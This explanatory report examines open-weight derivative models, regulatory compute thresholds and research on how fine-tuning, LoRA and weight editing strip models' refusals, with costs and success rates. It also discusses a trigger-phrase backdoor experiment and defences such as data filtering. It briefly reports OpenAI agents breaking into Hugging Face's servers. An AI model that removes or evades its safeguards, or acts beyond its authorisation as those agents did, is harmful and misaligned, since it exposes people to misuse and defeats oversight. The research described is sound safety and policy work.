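# Open-weight derivative models: fine-tuning, misuse and the compute threshold for separate obligations

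## Open weights, derivative models and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The released model is the base model, and the organisation that first trained it is the base developer. A copy or modified version is a derivative model, and whoever makes one is a derivative developer. Derivative developers adapt models to new languages, specialist fields or cheaper hardware. They can also remove a model's safeguards (the measures meant to prevent harmful use) with little further training. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when a person who modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. A spring 2024 version of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models, would have obliged base developers to place reasonable requirements on derivative developers and to give them the information they would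 need to tell whether their own training had crossed a compute threshold. European and American lawmakers have since tried other answers.

### Weights and the stages of training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. Training starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them in small steps. If θ is all the weights together and L(θ) is the model's error on a batch of examples, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. After enough steps, the weights hold nearly everything that distinguishes the finished model from an untrained one, so anyone with the weights file and the code to run it has the model. The file can be very large.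 Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Developers train models in two broad stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which gives it general knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe this as weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computation but a good deal of human labour. It includes supervised training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.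 The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights as the rest of post-training, in the same way. A developer cannot store refusals in a separate, protected part of the model, so anyone who can train the model further can change those weights again.

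Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on additional data. Engineers use the word both for the developer's own post-training and for what outsiders do after release, and the two are technically the same operation. It can add abilities as well as change how a model responds. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking its earlier K3, replacing some of its internal layers with a more efficient design and running large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Had another company done this, K3.1 Pro would be a derivative of K3, and a more capable one. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on over 17,500 real working sessions, IT之家 reports a net improvement over the average model of 0.9% for K3 and 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues find that, across the industry, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation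 at the time of use.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can read the traffic, filter requests and answers, ban users, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said that it had banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to migrate or break, according to the newsletter AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

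None of this affects copies on other people's computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people can copy and redistribute the weights and run them on private systems where no one can monitor their use, so releasing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

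Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because almost any cloud company can host one and sell access. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) found an outside host selling DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.18 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process), compared with $0.28 from DeepSeek itself. The host can monitor its own customers but the base developer can't, and customers who dislike one host's rules can switch to another.

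Hardware limits who can run the largest models privately. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format, and the configuration that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists for serving it needs 64 or more accelerator chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These requirements keep out hobbyists, but not companies, states or anyone able to rent the machines.

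Open-weight releases also include less than open-source ones. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Most well-known families, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, come as weights alone. Developers of derivative models therefore know little about what went into the base model or how much compute its training took. They need the compute figure if they must compare it with the compute used for fine-tuning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, lists one for Kimi K2.5 in its table of models but none for GLM-5.

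### The kinds of derivative

The simplest derivative is an unmodified copy. It behaves like the original and keeps the safeguards built into the model, but it runs without any filters and monitoring that the base developer applied to its own hosted version.

A full fine-tune updates all the weights. It is the most flexible method and the most demanding, because the developer needs enough memory for the whole model and for the values used to compute each weight's update.

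Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the derivative developer trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), with r much smaller than d or k, and then uses W + BA in place of W. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix holds 100 million weights. With r = 10, for example, the developer trains only 200,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many. According to AI Central, adapting a general model to a specialised task this way takes hours on a single high-end chip. The developer can publish the added numbers as a small separate file, which others can attach to their own copy of the base model.

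Weight editing changes the weights directly by calculation, without training on new data. An ordinary example is rounding each weight to fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller machines. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro shrinks from 5.6 terabytes to about 1.4. Other edits are meant to change the model's behaviour, for example by removing its refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under a search term for such versions on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. That count may include duplicates and failed attempts, but the practice is clearly not rare.

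A merge combines the weights of several models into one. In the simplest version, the models derive from the same base model and the developer takes a weighted average, θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, where the shares aᵢ add up to one. The merged model can combine skills from each parent model. A fault is harder to trace to any one parent, because there are several, possibly made by different people under different licences.

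Lastly, a developer can leave the weights unchanged and combine the model with other software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (such as GPT-5) from the system (such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, filters, web access and more). The added software can make the model safer, as filters do, or more capable. Tools and memory, for example, turn a model that answers questions into an agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision.

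Only the two fine-tuning methods use a significant amount of training compute. Copying, editing, averaging and wrapping a model in software use little or none, so a threshold based on training compute will not cover them, however much they change the model's behavior.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so it works with closed models too. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. No part of the student is copied from the teacher. But if the student began as someone's open-weight model, it is a derivative of that model, and its new abilities come from the teacher, whose developer may never have agreed to share them.

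### Why people make derivatives

Much of this activity is ordinary engineering. A hospital group may want a model trained further on radiological images, or a publisher may want one that handles a language the original developer neglected. Running the model in-house keeps patient records or trade secrets off other companies' servers, and no supplier can change or retire it. Cost is another reason to use these models. In figures reported by Hindustan Times in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its tests at $0.04 for DeepSeek's best system and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable.

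Security researchers also use open-weight models because closed models sometimes refuse legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so its staff turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed their claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, but the Hugging Face incident is a real case of closed models failing a defender.

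### How capable open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) gives the most recent overall estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 93-day lag is at the short end of the published range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

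The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This would be expected if developers had tuned open models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show a similar pattern. By Moonshot's own figures, it scores within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by more than seven points. On Agent Arena, it ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

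The lag also varies by subject, and for misuse the figure on hacking probably matters more than the average. In July 2026 AISI placed the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months on 16 October for GLM-5.3, then the leading open model on its cyber index. Three weeks later Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which by the company's own results is much better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting software flaws (74.7 against 54.4 on one test, where GPT-6 Astra scores 100), so the lag may already be shorter. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each.

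### Who answers for the result

Suppose someone downloads a capable model, fine-tunes away its refusals and publishes the result, and a third person uses it to do harm. The base developer created the capability, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The base developer alone also chose what went into the model, which affects what it can do. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training and that, according to the company, the released model solves 81% of the problems on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. But the base developer did not remove the refusals, cannot see who did, and cannot recall the copies.

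Derivative developers deliberately change a model's behaviour, which seems a good reason to hold them responsible, but not all of them could meet legal obligations. Some are large companies with lawyers. Others are individuals working under a pseudonym with one rented chip, who could not test a model for dangerous capabilities even if the law required it and who know only what the base developer has published about the base model. Regulators would often have nobody to enforce a rule against if it put every duty on derivative developers, but putting every duty on the base developer would hold that developer responsible for acts it cannot observe.

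Under a compute threshold, the base developer remains the responsible developer unless fine-tuning uses more than a set amount of compute, in which case the derivative developer becomes one. Such a threshold is attractive because compute can be measured. But the amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model becomes, since removing refusals takes so little training.

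## How fine-tuning removes safety training

Removing a model's refusals takes little training because safety training changes the model only slightly. It makes the model less likely to answer certain requests but leaves intact most of what the model learned in pre-training, including whatever it would need to answer them. In the models researchers have studied most closely, much of the change is in the first few words of a reply.

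*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight models of that name, describes three steps of safety training. Meta collected prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, paired them with safe answers and trained the model on the pairs. It then trained a second model to score answers for safety and used the scores in reinforcement learning. Finally, it generated safer answers by adding an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. These steps teach the model what to say without deleting what it learned about explosives or malware.

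### The shallow account

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the request x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole harmful reply h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case of a model that never starts the harmful reply but is certain to finish it if anything gets it past the first token. They call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens, and argue that current methods are largely of this kind.

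The evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Without safety training, the pre-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the pre-trained Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", those figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The pre-trained models already continued a refusal once it had been started, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making that opening likely.

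They also compared the safety-trained and pre-trained versions position by position along harmful answers. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position k is

Dₖ = Σ P_safe(v) log [P_safe(v) / P_pre(v)],

summed over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Dₖ was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with this, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

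Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness in the opening tokens. When the team trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the opening tokens had the largest errors and so caused the largest corrections. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. When the team instead penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens lightly, the share reached only 4.6%. This is the best evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the researchers intervened on them directly and the outcome changed. The penalty doesn't protect open-weight models, because derivative developers choose their own training method.

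Ordinary training practice may explain the pattern. People who write example answers do not start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the developer rarely penalises what would have followed one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. The loss on a token with probability p is −log p, and the correction it causes shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the pre-trained model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training hardly changes the later positions.

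But shallowness is not the whole reason that fine-tuning works, because deeper safety training does not stop it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening, which cut the success rate of supplying five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke this model, although less completely in several cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a different order of training made the suppression of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strong at positions 20 to 100, so shallowness is not inevitable. However, that result concerns how the model handles a harmful opening, and a model that handles one well can still lose its refusals through further training.

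Other causes probably contribute. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a theory of "elasticity", in which a fine-tuned model reverts towards its pre-training behaviour because the pre-training data far outweighs the safety data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds evidence that refusals depend on a small fraction of a network's units. It also cites experiments in which hidden behaviours that researchers had implanted survived later safety training, so not everything a model learns is as fragile as its refusals.

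A network may still register harm after a shallow change in its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state, read at certain positions, separates harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply goes on. *Minionese* (2026) cites work in which the internal signals for "harmful" and "refuse" were separable. Fine-tuning may therefore cut the link between the two and leave the recognition of harm intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the shallow account in selected models but does not show that later training affects only style. That seems about right, because the account explains why a few updates can do so much damage but not why deeper training fails to prevent it.

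### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

The most direct way to remove refusals is to train the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Researchers measure the result in several ways. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A harmfulness score, usually assigned by another model, rates how fully the answers comply. Retained ability is the model's performance on ordinary tests, which researchers check because a model that loses its refusals can also become useless.

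In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through the company's API. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, with 30 requests in each of 11 categories based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

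| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2: harmfulness rate before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples with no explicitly harmful content, written to make the model obedient (highest result) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Ordinary harmless instructions, first collection | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
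| Ordinary harmless instructions, second collection | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions in different experiments. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so both models had learned from a handful of examples to comply much more generally. But developers had used thousands or millions of data points to teach the models to refuse.

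Safety training was no harder to remove from a larger model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on preparing examples and renting a single chip. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95%) of their 783 harmful test requests, and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). A person read all the altered model's replies to catch refusals that automatic matching had missed. These counts do not measure the quality of the answers. Scores on two general tests went from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83, with no visible loss of performance.

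The cost then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported costs of under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and a drop in the chip time needed from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. These costs cover only chip rental, while the earlier $200 figure also included the cost of examples, so part of the apparent fall comes from counting different expenses. Later users don't need to pay even that much, because the added LoRA weights fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that others can share.

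None of these experiments used a model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Llama model tested. Removing Kimi's refusals would cost more than a few dollars, but probably still very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to develop a leading system.

### Accidental loss through harmless data

The last two rows of the table show the results of fine-tuning that was not meant to remove safety training. After training on everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to between a quarter and a third of the harmful requests, and Llama 2 to between an eighth and a sixth. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than those in other categories.

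The effect also depends heavily on the model and the task. In 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate rose to 15.4% when they trained it to write database queries, but only to 3.3% when they trained it on school mathematics. Gemma started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% on all three tasks. Many developers of derivative models would think to check only performance on the task they trained for, which improved in both models.

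Models that process sound can also lose their safety training by accident during fine-tuning. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three such models and found that the success rate of harmful requests rose in some cases from single digits to as high as 87.12%. The researchers reached that peak by fine-tuning on harmless recordings they had specially selected, so it is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary developer should expect.

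Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* sorts the explanations into those about the model, such as shallow training and elasticity, and those about the data, such as how closely the new examples resemble the safety training data. Both kinds could be true, and the difference between Llama 2 and Gemma suggests the data is not the only factor.

A derivative developer can remove safety training by accident, without any work beyond the fine-tuning it already planned. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never retests the model's safety. Such a company can publish a less safe model without knowing it.

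### Weight editing

Editing a model's weights can remove its refusals because of how models represent refusal. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that a single direction in this space controlled refusal in each chat model it examined. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of the activations along this direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Because the weights determine the activations, editing the weights can make the loss of refusals permanent.

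Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Several components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction. Claims that edited models never refuse are therefore probably too strong, but a model that still refuses some requests can be useful to someone with bad intentions.

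Editing a model to remove its guardrails now takes very little time, equipment or expertise. In May 2026 the Financial Times used ready-made software to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

### Measurements across models and attacks

Until recently, each research team used its own models, tests and training choices, so their results were hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. Six attacks used harmful fine-tuning, two used fine-tuning on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal activations while it ran, without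 changing the weights.

The researchers tried many configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were.

Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A specialised form of harmful fine-tuning was the most effective attack, averaging 0.84 and producing the top score in 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using a standard method. Other kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. The attack on activations had comparatively mild effects on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on harmless data again did some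 damage. The undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.35 afterwards, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks.

Larger models did not seem safer. In preliminary tests with harmful LoRA training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a smaller Llama model. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by the standards of late 2026.

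The 10% limit on lost ability is the most useful part of the design. Without it, the search for harmful answers produced a version of Qwen3-8B whose score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Its compliance with harmful requests made it look dangerous, but it may have been too damaged to give practical help. Readers of studies that report only refusals can't distinguish such a model from a competent one.

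A high score after tampering can also mislead if the score before tampering is missing. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.64 before Hossain and colleagues tampered with it, so tampering accounts for only part of the 0.90 it reached. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their pre-trained counterparts, while post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful. The post-trained Llama models seem to have scored higher because they gave better answers, since refusal rates were similar. The score combines how often a model complies with how well it answers, and a developer trying to predict the harm from a release would want to know each separately.

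### How many altered models there are

In May, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of Meta and Google models, which responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The developer of one editing tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025 and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this kind of editing a known technical challenge for all open models and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

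In the same month, NPR counted over 6,000 weight-edited models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). CBS News later found more than 8,000. An American counterterrorism research consortium told NPR that edited models on the site now outnumber those whose guardrails were removed by other methods, which would include fine-tuning.

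These counts show that altered models are easy to get, but they are a poor measure of harm. Besides duplicates, they may include repeated downloads by one user and copies that never run. Some people want an unrestricted model for security research, for simulating terrorist attacks in police work, or because the original kept refusing innocent questions. The counts also miss altered models that people never publish, which may include the ones that matter most.

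Nobody can monitor private use, so the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes users who said they had generated pornography, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a cybercrime forum member who recommended an editing tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Even good data on misuse would not settle what they call marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A person who gets a dangerous answer from an altered model might have been able to find it elsewhere.

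### Whether closed models have the same weakness

Some closed providers let customers fine-tune their models without releasing the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts the result. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting the release of weights therefore does not remove the fundamental vulnerability.

Experiments suggest that keeping a model's weights secret does not make its safety training harder to remove. In 2023 tests, fine-tuning removed refusals more completely from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo than from the open-weight Llama 2. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) put the cost of doing the same to GPT-4 at under $245, including an estimated $63 for the fine-tuning itself.

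OpenAI's checks also worked poorly at the time. According to Qi and colleagues, the company's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. A stricter screen based on GPT-4 flagged all 100 but missed the examples that only taught obedience. Testing the finished model can also fail to reveal harmful behavior. The team trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase, and its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary requests and 63.3% with the phrase. They told OpenAI before publishing so the company could act on the results, and these figures may not describe its service today.

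A provider has more control when customers fine-tune a model through its service than when it releases the weights. It can refuse a training job, mix in examples of safe behaviour, test the result and withdraw it. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. This defence is imperfect, but a provider can impose it on every customer. The customer never receives the weights and so cannot edit them or pass on a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a provider can detect and revoke a malicious fine-tune, but can do neither with open weights. The claim about detection is generous, given what OpenAI's screening missed, but a provider that finds the problem a month late can still shut the model down.

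Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, so it could respond to the results only by changing its later models. Pre-release tests also lose much of their value. Toh and Jain point out that a base model can pass an evaluation that its derivatives would fail, and that nothing ensures anyone will evaluate those derivatives before they are used.

Gomes is right that keeping weights closed does not stop fine-tuning from removing safety training, but this does not mean that closed and open-weight releases are equally risky. A closed provider that offers fine-tuning with little checking may be no safer than an open-weight release until someone notices the problem, though only the closed provider can then fix it.

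### Losing refusals and gaining abilities

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to more of what it can already do, but does not make it more capable. When Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's safety training, its scores on general tests barely changed, and they considered the potential for misusing models of that time limited. A weak model without refusals will answer a question about weapons, but may well answer it wrongly. The usual measures may not reveal the error, because an answer can be compliant, specific and convincing without being correct.

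Removing a model's refusals matters more as base models improve. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks, so removing its refusals would expose an ability that Llama 2 did not have. Removing refusals exposes much less if the base model never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI relied partly on this for its open-weight GPT-OSS models and filtered dangerous material out of their training data. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, but showing this takes different experiments, in which skilled testers train the model for the task and check whether its answers work.

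## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Before release, a base developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or make its safeguards harder to remove. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of training or editing it withstands before it fails. Ordinary safety training has very little, and researchers have spent several years looking for more resistant methods.

### Filtering the pre-training data

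If the developer deletes every document on a dangerous subject before pre-training, the model is unlikely to learn it, and a later user has to teach the subject from scratch. Several companies had said they did this, but none had published exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea publicly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, varying how the text was filtered. They targeted biology that might help someone build a weapon, but for safety they used as a proxy expert-level but fairly harmless facts about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. A model that lacks these facts should also lack the dangerous ones that build on them.

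The filter had two stages. The first was a quick check against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had drawn from scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to delete. In a labelled sample, the word list alone caught 98% of the target documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, so the classifier was useful for separating the two.

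The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the list flagged. That removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage on selected text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

Filtering added about 0.83% to the compute used for training. A full training run took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took another 2.62 × 10²⁰.

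The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the target biology and about the same on general tests. On a multiple-choice biology test where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model got 43.0% and the filtered ones got 34% to 35%. On a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without the alternatives, the unfiltered model got 36.3%, while the strictly filtered one got 24.4% and the mildly filtered one 26.8%, both close to what guessing would give. Average scores on four general tests were 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% for the strictly filtered one and 57.9% for the mildly filtered one.

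The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences, applied after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models' scores on the target biology also did not change after harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles. A derivative developer who adapts such a model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

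How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect suitable training text to be scarcer than compute, since the proxy test and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but much weaker for a state laboratory with its own experts and documents.

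#### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself.

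O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage by searching could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a small model, but a stronger one could explain a paper that the person did not understand or combine ten papers into a plan. The missing facts would then matter less than the model's reasoning.

Another defence, circuit breaking, partly closed the gap. The developer trains a small set of added weights to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text but not of other text. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the abstract. On its own, the method quickly stopped working under harmless fine-tuning, but combined with filtering it improved resistance to several attacks. No combination worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

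The researchers also added false biology to the training data, on the theory that real biology would be harder to teach to a model that had learned false information than to one that lacked the knowledge. This did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents exposed the models to biological language, which helped them guess.

#### What filtering suits

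Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of pre-training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to delete. A developer that filters its data still needs to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training remains easy to remove.

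Filtering training data may also work poorly against hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved most of the problems on Moonshot's internal hacking test, even though the company had left cybersecurity data out of the model's training.

The evidence comes from small and fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard version of the biology test, did not train the models to chat, and measured knowledge only with fixed questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. Nobody has shown publicly whether a model of that size, trained on far more text, would still lack the filtered-out facts or would infer them from related ones.

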